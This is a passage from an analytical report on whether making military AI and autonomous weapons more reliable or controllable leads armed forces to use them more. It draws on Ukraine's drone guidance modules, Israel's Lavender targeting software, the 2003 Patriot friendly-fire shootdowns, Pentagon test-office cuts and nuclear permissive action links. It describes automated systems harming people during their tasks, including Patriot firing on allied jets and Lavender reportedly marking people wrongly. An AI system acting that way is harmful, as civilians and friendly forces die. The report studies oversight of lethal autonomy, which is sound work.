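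A rival bill would impose a restraint that does not depend on reliability. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would bar an unmanned weapon from choosing new targets if it lost contact with its operator, however well it had done in trials.

### Eight barriers to autonomous drones

Rules are only part of what slows a military down. Steckler's paper sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones in the US military into eight groups and considers what would happen to them in a total war against an equal such as China. It draws on Steckler's experience as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities. The third column below is this report's interpretation, since Steckler does not classify the obstacles by how they relate to reliability.

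| Barrier | What it consists of | Does it concern reliability or trust? | In a total war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Weak onboard computing, scarce training data, smoke, decoys | Yes | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Attachment to crewed aircraft and familiar tactics | Slightly | Persists at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Slow purchasing and divided responsibilities | No | Eases quickly |
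| Political obstacles | Budget disputes, protected programmes, public protest | Slightly | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Costly labour and dependence on Chinese parts | No | The worst shortages remain |
| Testing and evaluation | Proving that a weapon works in realistic conditions | Yes | Speeds up, but a minimum standard remains |
| Integration complexities | Missing doctrine, training, logistics and airspace control | Partly, through soldiers' trust | Remains difficult |
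| Oversight constraints | Human approval for the use of force | Partly, but also law and accountability | Some steps speed up, but people probably keep the authority |

Two of the eight barriers are mainly about reliability, and trust is an important part of a third. That count is a poor guide to how much each barrier matters. Steckler argues that the technical problems come first, because the other barriers hardly matter until an autonomous drone is physically possible. Even with perfect software, though, an army would still be short of batteries, trained crews and officers willing to change their tactics.

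Barriers other than unreliability held back the Replicator Initiative, a Pentagon programme from 2023. It aimed to deliver thousands of expendable autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. Two officials who had worked on it blamed bureaucracy. The armed services controlled the money and insisted on their existing contracts, and two separate offices managed the purchase of a single drone, one handling the aircraft and the other its munition. Most of the drones that did arrive were Switchblades, an unreliable weapon that limited testing had left unprepared for the heavy jamming in Ukraine.

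The technical barrier also differs between weapons. The best object-detection models that fit on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 per cent worse than the laboratory versions. A large aircraft can carry better sensors and more computing power, and Steckler thinks capable autonomy is probably within reach for the YFQ-44A, an unmanned aircraft designed to fly with fighter jets. If unreliability holds armed forces back, it will probably stop doing so for expensive aircraft sooner than for cheap quadcopters.

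Enemies will also try to make AI weapons fail, so a weapon that passes its trials may become unreliable again when an opponent learns how it identifies targets. American marines once defeated an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt data and exploit weaknesses in algorithms.

Steckler expects that even in a total war, commanders would refuse equipment that put their own forces at unacceptable risk. The military would then be more likely to buy large numbers of cheaper, less capable drones than to wait for the most advanced autonomous ones. Distrust would therefore affect which drones an army used without necessarily reducing the number of attacks. The commanders' standard also concerns danger to their own side, so a drone that sometimes struck foreign civilians but never its own troops could meet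 it. Only law, policy or conscience would then keep the army from using that drone.

### What Ukraine's forces do with imperfect autonomy

Ukraine is already fighting for survival, so its experience partly tests that prediction. Steckler reports that Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve unmanned systems and can now do it in as little as two weeks. When asked about the risk of fielding technology that fails at the front, a soldier replied, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." A failure does little harm when the drone is cheap and another is ready to fly.

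Ukrainian units widely use AI to assist human pilots. One company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module for about $300 that keeps a drone flying towards its pilot's chosen target if the radio link fails. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, although the strikes were still imprecise. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but could make mistakes.

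Ukraine has been much slower to remove the pilot. Steckler says that neither Ukraine nor anyone else has adopted fully autonomous systems at scale, because humans still outperform them and users tolerate less unreliability when the consequences of failure are worse. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. However, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) lists Ukraine, Gaza, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh as places where forces had already used fully autonomous weapons. The two accounts are compatible if a few units have used such weapons while most drones still depend on a pilot. They may also define "fully autonomous" differently.

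US forces also treat advising and deciding differently. The Maven Smart System helps them find and process targets, including in the war with Iran. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 to 1,000 a day, and that adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. Only months earlier, the Action Plan had described such models as hard to predict, but their unpredictability did not keep them out of targeting. But in May 2026, Lieutenant General Lawrence Ferguson, who leads the Army's special operations command, told senators that AI was a tool for prompting human action and did not replace human decision-making.

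The first link therefore holds better for autonomous weapons than for military AI as a whole. Both armed forces accept imperfect software when a person chooses the target, but both have been slow to let software choose targets itself. Some of that slowness is a preference for what works better, rather than restraint in the ordinary sense. An army may keep its pilots, for example, because they hit more targets. The worry still applies in that case, because software that outperformed the pilots would remove that reason for keeping them.

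### Weapons that commanders set aside

The best-known candidate for a weapon that went unused because commanders distrusted it is the anti-ship Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fielded in the 1980s. It could fly far beyond the horizon to a Soviet ship's last known position, search the area with its own radar and attack what it found. By then the ship might have moved, and a merchant vessel might be there instead. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that officers were reluctant to rely on the missile because they could not be sure what it would hit. The Navy withdrew it in the 1990s without having fired it in combat.

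The Navy had other reasons besides distrust to withdraw the missiles. The Soviet fleet was no longer a threat, and the Navy could convert the missiles to attack targets on land, which it had more use for. The distrust also went beyond malfunctions, because a missile in perfect working order could still hit the wrong ship, and its crew could not call it back. The Navy has since developed a new anti-ship Tomahawk with a data link that lets operators redirect it in flight. The weapon returned after control improved, which fits the worry that better control makes use more likely, but it also returned after China's navy had grown.

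People often cite a second case, the SWORDS robots, which were small tracked vehicles with a machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired by remote control. The US Army sent three to Iraq in 2007, where they never fired in combat. In April 2008, news reports wrongly said the Army had pulled them out after a gun moved without a command. *Popular Mechanics*, which had carried the story, soon published a correction. The unintended movements had happened in earlier testing, and the robots were still in Iraq. The Army was cautious with them, though, and soldiers kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags. Kevin Fahey, the Army official whose remarks had started the story, was worried about the programme's future as well as people's safety. He warned that after one really bad incident it could take 10 or 20 years to try again.

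Steckler describes a clearer case of disuse. From 2014, the Army paired its Apache attack helicopters with the Shadow, an unarmed reconnaissance drone. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they went to war, and one company commander explained that they had "more reliable and lethal" reconnaissance aircraft available. Yet the Army kept the programme until 2025 and kept publishing papers that praised it.

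Reliability was only one of the Shadow's problems. It took a long time to launch, could not fly in some wind and rain that Apaches could handle, and gave busy pilots another system to troubleshoot. Infantry units had valued the same drone when they used it only to watch the ground. A more dependable Shadow might still have been left behind because it did not suit the job.

The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for reconnaissance and targeting, fits the expected pattern better. Northrop Grumman won the contract in 2012 and flew the aircraft within about a year, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, after six years of development and safety assessments. A series of accidents in 2020 led the Navy to ground the fleet for months, and in 2024 it decided to retire the aircraft. Concern about failures reduced the Fire Scout's use, at least for a time. Neither the Fire Scout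 nor the Shadow chose targets to attack, so both cases are better evidence of how the services treat unreliable aircraft in general than of how they would treat autonomous weapons.

The one case that involves AI directly comes from the fighting between the US Navy and Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024. A defence official told Steckler that a warship's captain had postponed installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The official is the only source for this account, which mentions no fault in the software. Steckler attributes the delay to a lack of doctrine and training, which better engineering alone would not have provided.

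### Trust and measured reliability

The captain's decision shows that a commander's trust in software may not match its reliability. Tests can measure how often software fails, but commanders act on how often they believe it fails. That belief may come from test results, training, rumour or one alarming experience.

Ground troops' distrust of remotely piloted drones may have little to do with software. In a 2017 article subtitled "The 'Warm Fuzzy' Problem", Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported that the preferences of people who direct air strikes from the ground depended on operational risk. They favoured crewed aircraft when friendly troops were in danger, according to a later Brookings article by Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College. A human pilot flew the aircraft in either case, from the cockpit or remotely, so their distrust of drones cannot have been simply a response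 to unreliable AI.

The Brookings article also presents experimental evidence that US service members can be sceptical of working alongside AI-enhanced technologies. Their willingness depends on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations, so better performance could raise trust, but so could closer human supervision of the same machine. Older evidence also points to several causes. CNAS (2020) cites a 2019 RAND Corporation report that found three obstacles to the Pentagon's adoption of AI: resistance to change, people's fear of losing their value to the organisation, and a general lack of trust in the technology. More reliable software would not reassure someone who expects it to take their job, and might make the fear worse.

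Low trust does not necessarily stop a weapon from being used, because officers can approve AI-enhanced technologies that they do not trust, as Lushenko argued in 2023. This finding weakens the first link more than a survey showing high trust would, because it means that even a force full of sceptical officers may go ahead. But it concerns what officers say they would approve, and saying yes in a survey is easier than sending an untrusted weapon into battle. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), an experiment on trust in AI for strategic decisions, has the same limit. Its conjoint design varies several features of a hypothetical system at once to find out which of them affect trust. This can show what officers care about, but not how they act in command.

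People may also trust software for poor reasons. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI showed slight algorithm aversion, which is reluctance to take a machine's advice. Automation bias, which is relying too much on that advice, appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not carry over to trained officers. If it does, a short course on AI could make soldiers more willing to follow a targeting system even though the system is no more reliable.

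Training can also make trust more accurate. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) separates acquiring military AI from building troops' trust in it and their ability to use it responsibly. It recommends learning from companies that introduce autonomous products and use customers' feedback to improve later versions. Soldiers who reported failures this way would learn where the software could not be trusted, and might use it more in some places and less in others.

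Public opinion affects the politicians who decide what to field, and it too depends on more than reliability. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Horowitz reports two survey experiments with Americans. Respondents were much more willing to use autonomous weapons when the weapons would protect US troops, and more willing to develop them when other countries or armed groups were doing so. Better software could make people more likely to believe that the weapons would protect troops, but a rival's programme could raise support even if American software did not improve.

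The effect of distrust also depends on who feels it. The company commanders who left their Shadows behind and the captain who postponed the update had the authority to act on their doubts, which lower-ranking officers may lack. Steckler describes an Army culture that promotes people who report success and gives junior leaders few ways to report problems, and recommends anonymous channels for troops to flag failing systems. Without such channels, the people who decide whether to field a weapon may not know it is unreliable, even when soldiers do.

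## Do armed forces field unreliable weapons anyway, and what accidents follow?

The counter-argument rests on the claim that armed forces field unreliable weapons anyway, and US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has come close to making that practice policy. On 9 January 2026, he sent commanders and senior officials an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. He wrote that they had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He did not define alignment, but he presumably meant that some systems will do things their users did not intend.

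Suppose the whole force shares that attitude. Then a researcher who withholds a technique for making drones dependable doesn't keep any drones out of service. The army fields them with the fault unfixed, and civilians die in accidents that the technique would have prevented. Publishing it would not have led to more missions, because the army wasn't waiting for it. The argument depends on whether armed forces behave differently when they know a weapon is unreliable.

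Hegseth requires vendors to be able to deploy their latest models to the military within 30 days of public release, and the leaders of seven priority projects to report monthly on how fast they deploy. His strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". It also creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. Directive 3000.09, which requires reviews of autonomous weapons, is department policy, so the board could waive those reviews, although the strategy does not mention the directive.

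In Trammell's model, the force Hegseth describes has a negative k, meaning it considers going without the technology worse than the accidents. Better software makes such a force safer. But the strategy covers office work as well as combat, and one priority project gives commercial AI models to three million staff. Officials may tolerate mistakes in a chatbot that they would not tolerate in a missile. Other projects are closer to lethal force, such as Agent Network, which develops AI agents for battle management up to "kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Hegseth also wrote that the leading models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day", so confidence in the technology may partly explain the hurry.

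### Fewer people to find the faults

The Pentagon's operational test office independently checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth ordered cuts to the office in 2025, citing a review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). According to Scanlon's *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. Only 106 of the 126 posts were filled (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). By September 2025 the office was back up to 45.

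The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes the effects of the cuts in its audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Test officials told the auditors that they had to take on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this made troops more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Their office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in the next. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished their tests and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. Scanlon's article in Defense News adds that the audit identified a risk but did not confirm any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops unnoticed.

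The word "undocumented" matters for the counter-argument. If officials field a weapon after reading a bad test report, their decision shows that unreliability does not deter them, but it doesn't show this if they never received a report. Cuts to testing will leave more officials uninformed and make it harder for outsiders to tell whether an official knew. In August 2026, two Democratic members of Congress protested that the test office had removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

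Hegseth defended the general approach in a speech in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The reasoning is respectable, because soldiers who wait years for a drone are also in danger, and accident statistics don't count the deaths a late weapon would have prevented. This favours early fielding whenever a flawed weapon is better than what the troops already have, but if nobody has tested the weapon properly, they find out in combat whether it is better.

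Hegseth also announced plans on 30 September 2026 for a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Congress would have to authorise it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that an internal memorandum from 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a first working version. The memorandum's main deadlines concern a commander, career fields for robotics and legal powers, which fits the Carnegie paper's finding that organisation, as well as technology, holds drones back. Many of the drones the command would manage may have pilots, so the plan is not evidence that the Pentagon will let machines choose targets.

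Before these reforms, at least, the Pentagon often did not simply field whatever it had. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes and finds that the major ones take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered a fast-track route, the middle tier of acquisition, with immature technology. Some of the fast-track programmes ended without producing anything fit to field. Immature technology delayed these programmes, as we would expect if greater reliability makes use more likely. However, they are mostly ships, aircraft and missiles, and a service may be much less willing to wait for a cheap drone to mature.

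In February 2026 the test office oversaw only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes, and its staff feared that the services would use the fast track to avoid tests the law requires.

### Ten AI projects

GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, examines whether the Pentagon follows its own "responsible AI" tenets, six guidelines from 2021 on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. The auditors surveyed ten officials about one project each, including software that recognises targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

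The six reports of risks may be the least worrying finding, because identifying risks is part of a developer's job and the four teams that had found none may not have looked as hard. The gaps in requirements are more serious, because contractors build and test what the requirements specify. The doubts about monitoring directly concern controllability, because an operator cannot correct a fault that nobody sees.

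The other answers were better, with seven officials expecting continuous monitoring and nine saying their organisations had set up oversight bodies or begun to, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage and may still add the missing requirements before they are fielded. The survey covered only ten of at least 378 projects, and the GAO warned against generalising from them. It ran from June to August 2025, so it cannot show the effect of Hegseth's strategy.

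These answers look more like neglect than a decision to accept known faults. The Pentagon had filled only three of the ten posts in the division that promotes responsible AI, and the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

The same audit contains evidence for the worry that more reliable military AI will be used more. According to a plan the Pentagon adopted in 2022, responsible AI would build trust and accuracy, overcome hesitancy and so speed up adoption. The Pentagon evidently believed that distrust was slowing the use of AI, and regarded the additional use as a benefit. If distrust was slowing it, work that makes military AI more trustworthy also removes a restraint on its use.

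### Guided drones in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine who fit guidance modules to their drones accept failure rates that would ground a passenger aircraft. At the midpoints of the ranges in the previous section, 75 of every 100 drones reach their targets with the module, compared with 15 without it. Even if the software switched to the wrong object in a fifth of those 75 cases, 60 drones would still reach the right target, four times as many as without the module.

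The unit compares the software with a pilot whose radio link the enemy is jamming. A drone without the module usually crashes when the link fails, so even mediocre software can be an improvement. An error generally wastes a drone worth a few hundred dollars, and no crew is aboard. However, the figures only count drones that reach their targets, and a drone that reaches a tank may still miss the part its small warhead could damage.

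Reliability still matters to these units, which fitted the module because it made the drone work more often. If they already launch every drone the factories can supply, they are at the ceiling, in Trammell's terms, and the improvement adds no launches. But they still hit more targets, which is the purpose of the purchase for a country under invasion.

Front-line troops also abandon weapons that fail too often. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that in 2024 Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using the Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril, after some crashed or missed their targets. The soldiers had other drones. The counter-argument is therefore too strong if it means that soldiers at war will use any weapon, however unreliable.

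Less is known about Russian practice. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, used AI running on a small commercial computer to search for and select targets by itself. If so, it is more autonomous than a module that follows a target chosen by a pilot. Investigators can learn from a wreck's components what a drone was built to do, but not how often it chose the right target or what Russian commanders knew about its errors when they sent it. The V2U and the Lancet show that Russia fields weapons with some autonomy, but not whether it does so despite knowing they are unreliable.

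### An error rate the users had measured

Lavender, the Israeli software that recommended people in Gaza as targets, is more direct evidence, because its users reportedly knew how often it was wrong. Yuval Abraham reported on it in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. The software rated residents by how closely their data resembled those of known militants, and at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people. Early in the war, officers checked several hundred of its choices by hand and found about 90 per cent were linked to Hamas. The army then let units use the lists widely.

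If that rate held for the entire list, about 3,700 people on it had little or no connection to the group. Abraham's sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Women did not serve in the militants' armed wings, so this check caught women listed by mistake, but it missed most of the men wrongly listed because their data looked suspicious.

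The Israeli military rejected this account. It said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, that it did not identify militants, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. No outside body has measured the error rate, so the 10 per cent figure depends on what the officers told Abraham.

On their account, Lavender supports both positions. The army accepted that it would wrongly mark one person in ten, as the counter-argument predicts. But it approved Lavender for general use only after the check showed accuracy that the army considered good enough. Had the check shown 50 per cent, the army might have kept Lavender in a smaller role. If so, better accuracy made large-scale use possible, as the worry predicts.

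Misidentification was also a small part of the danger to civilians. The officers said that in the early weeks the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 bystanders for each junior militant, often by bombing his home at night. With a limit of 15, ten strikes would hit one misidentified man and could kill up to 150 bystanders, though that is the number permitted, not the number who died. Perfect software would have spared the misidentified man without changing how many bystanders the army allowed each strike to kill.

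### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computer classifies the objects its radar tracks, and in automatic mode it can also fire at them. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, wrote for CNAS (2017) that Patriot was among the first American weapons to use "lethal autonomy" in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's main purpose was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

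Early on 23 March, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. The second had begun its descent when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the error to very broad classification rules, which programmers had based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. Narrower rules based on Iraq's known weapons might have excluded a descending jet.

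The battery then sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer. Its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. A simpler, unencrypted IFF mode might have helped, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit and had no wider view of friendly flights.

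The crew had about a minute to decide. It was trained to react quickly and trust the system, and it fired. If it had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the jet's path changed. The missile killed both men aboard. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed its rules in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

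On 2 April another Patriot unit destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the battery reported an Iraqi missile to a coordination centre, which also labelled the jet's track as a missile. Two batteries had reported the same threat, which seemed to confirm it. The centre ordered the battery that appeared to be the target to prepare for launch, and two interceptors were launched, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

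The public summary of the military's investigation did not explain the misidentification. Scharre's *Army of None* reports that after the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. The order to make the launchers ready removed that barrier while the system was still in automatic mode. By this account, the Army restricted Patriot after the first accident but lifted the restriction at the next apparent threat.

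### What the investigators found

Earlier tests had already exposed the central fault. Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying what it tracked. Engineers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and information about it did not reach training or operating procedures. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also noted that the encrypted identification-friend-or-foe (IFF) mode had performed poorly in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the determination to fix it.

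Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had made matters worse. Its crews then learned a culture that Hawley sums up as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Training consisted largely of drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training. This resembles risk compensation, except that the gain in reliability was partly imagined.

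Patriot's error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per target or per friendly flight. US units fired at 11 objects in the war, and two were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even very rare mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft made up a large share of the shots.

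These figures support the counter-argument. If better classification had made such mistakes ten times rarer, the expected number of friendly aircraft lost would have dropped from 2 to 0.2. Iraq would have fired the same number of missiles, so Patriot crews would have had no more legitimate targets. The enemy largely determines how often a purely defensive weapon fires. But an army can still respond to better software by using automatic mode more often or placing batteries closer to busy air routes.

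But better software alone might not have been enough. Hawley criticises developers for continuing to seek technical fixes, including more AI, when the combination of machine and crew was unreliable. The British inquiry listed contributing factors such as classification rules, flight routes and training. A working IFF set in the Tornado would have prevented the shot without any change to the Patriot.

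The Army kept Patriot. The Defense Science Board judged its missile defence "a substantial success" because the crews had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. The board wanted the Army to upgrade Patriot and give operators more control, and it expected that the system would have to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time in future wars. The Army later tested new software meant to correct many of the problems and worked with Hawley's team on changes to design and training. The reforms therefore prepared Patriot to operate more safely and in a wider role.

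Patriot is still widely used, and its role in an accident can be hard to establish. On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15s, whose crews all survived. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) describes conflicting reports, some blaming a Patriot battery and others a Kuwaiti fighter. Because the cause is unsettled, the incident cannot be counted as a failure of automation.

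### American drones that failed in tests

Several of the Pentagon's newer drones have failed before reaching combat. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a Navy drone boat stalled during a test off California because of a software fault, and that another hit it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the towing boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the incidents to software failures and human error.

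*The Wall Street Journal* described another test that year in which more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software stopped responding to commands. Sailors warned afterwards that people could die unless the problems were corrected. The newspaper also reported engine damage during a ground test of Anduril's YFQ-44A, the unmanned fighter that Steckler thought could soon have capable autonomy. That fault was mechanical, so we can learn little from it about the aircraft's software. Anduril replied that it tests to find failures and expects many of them.

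The company has a point, because a collision during a trial is evidence that testing works, provided the buyer waits for the repair. The Pentagon suspended a contract with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of the boats' autonomous software, but BlackSea, which made some of the boats, was already building dozens a month. When production runs alongside testing, the Navy can own many boats before it learns what is wrong with them. It may then store them, repair them or deploy them as they are.

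Evidence about other systems is thinner. Spredemann (2026) reports in *As Pentagon Races to Deploy AI, Operational Challenges Highlight Risks* that military AI has had mixed results in exercises, with systems stalling and software behaving unpredictably outside controlled settings.

### Do accidents slow later deployment?

If armed forces field faulty weapons but withdraw them after accidents, unreliability still restrains use, but only after the accidents have done harm. The US record is mixed. In April 2012 the Navy grounded an earlier model of its Fire Scout helicopter after two crashes about a week apart. The Army kept Patriot in combat after two fatal mistakes in 11 days. The services probably acted differently because the Navy had other aircraft for reconnaissance, whereas the troops in Kuwait had nothing else that could reliably stop a ballistic missile.

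An accident can also change a system without reducing its use. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that later inquiries also found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Navy kept its destroyers at sea, but in 2019 it announced that it would give up some automation by replacing their touch-screen throttles with mechanical ones.

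*Machine Failing* links such accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software. If this is right, withdrawing one faulty system may not prevent the next accident, because the same process will produce its replacement.

Evidence from combat accidents is also biased, because it covers only weapons that somebody decided to use. It cannot show how often unreliability kept a weapon out of combat. A fair test would track what happened to every weapon that did badly in trials. No public record allows that, and the removal of the test office's reports will make one harder to assemble.

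### Known faults and hidden ones

Whether a force knew about a fault before an accident is more informative than the accident itself, but the answer can be complicated, as another Patriot failure shows. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. In 1992, the GAO traced the failure to the system's clock.

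The computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact form in binary, so the computer's 24-bit memory cut each tenth short by about 0.000000095 seconds. After the battery had run for 100 hours, the computer had counted 3.6 million tenths, and the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong part of the sky.

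Israeli users had reported the drift two weeks earlier. The Army warned its units about very long running times but did not tell them how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock, but the crew at Dhahran did not know about the fault. Corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

| Case | What people knew beforehand | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | The Army knew of the clock error, and crews had only a vague warning | New software the next day, system kept |
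| Patriot, 2003 | Tests had shown misclassification, and crews still trusted the system | Brief restriction, then new software and training, system kept |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Officers reportedly measured an error rate of about 10 per cent | Large-scale use |
| Guidance modules in Ukraine | Soldiers see the failures themselves | Wide use, with a pilot choosing the target |
| US Navy drone boats, 2025 | Trials exposed the faults | One software contract suspended, other boats still in production |

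Lavender and the guidance modules are the best evidence for the counter-argument, because the people using them apparently knew how often they failed. Non-American forces used both, and a person formally approved each target. Neither case shows a force knowingly giving an unreliable machine the final choice. Patriot did have that choice in automatic mode, but it was defending against missile attacks that people might be too slow to stop.

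The Patriot crews of 2003 acted as people who worry about trust in machines would expect. They relied on the system because they believed it would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. If Hawley's test findings had reached them, they might have waited a few more seconds or switched out of automatic mode. Hawley is not certain that they would have, and allows that some users may have known about the problem and done little about it.

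If commanders know a weapon's error rate and use it anyway, lowering the rate saves lives and probably adds few missions. Telling commanders who do not know the rate may reduce use even before the software improves. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for telling them before the Pentagon awards a contract, because by the time a weapon is in service, its design has largely settled how much oversight is possible. The paper's proposed certification would require developers to state which uses a system is reliable enough for and which conditions are most likely to make it fail.

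## Did locks on nuclear weapons make them easier to deploy?

The accidents and error rates above mostly concern reliability. The closest parallel for controllability is the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in Europe in the 1960s so that nobody could fire them without permission. Declassified papers record what officials hoped and feared the locks would do. If better control leads a government to field a weapon more widely, this case should show it, because few weapons have given leaders more reason to fear losing control of them.

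### Always and never

Leaders want a nuclear weapon to work every time they order its use and never at any other time. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* calls this the "always-never dilemma", because measures that serve one demand often make the other harder to meet. A crew that can fire without anyone's permission could retaliate even after an attack had killed the president, but it could also start a war by itself.

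A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until it receives the right code. The political scientist Vipin Narang describes it as the most commonly cited negative control, meaning a device that keeps the people holding a weapon from using it until someone removes the block. A PAL cannot stop a crew that has the code or recall a missile in flight. Engineers rely mainly on other devices to prevent an explosion in a fire or plane crash.

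Before it had locks, the United States controlled some of its nuclear weapons by storing them in pieces. Many early bombs had their nuclear material in a separate capsule, which civilian custodians from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could guard until the president released it. In February 1956 the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that civilian custody of the most powerful weapons was making units in the field less ready. That April, President Eisenhower approved the automatic transfer of all finished weapons to the military in certain emergencies. Newer designs also sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon, so there was no capsule to withhold. The military was therefore moving weapons abroad under weaker physical controls several years before locks were available.

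### From the inspection to Kennedy's order

In November and December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases where allied crews stood ready to fly with American bombs. The physicist Harold Agnew, who advised the committee, later recalled seeing four fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear weapons and guarded by one young American soldier with a rifle. The bombs were legally in American custody, and that soldier was the only person enforcing it at the base. The committee recommended electronic devices to the president to improve both custody and command. Agnew asked engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, whether they could put a lock in the firing circuit, and they built one to show to officials.

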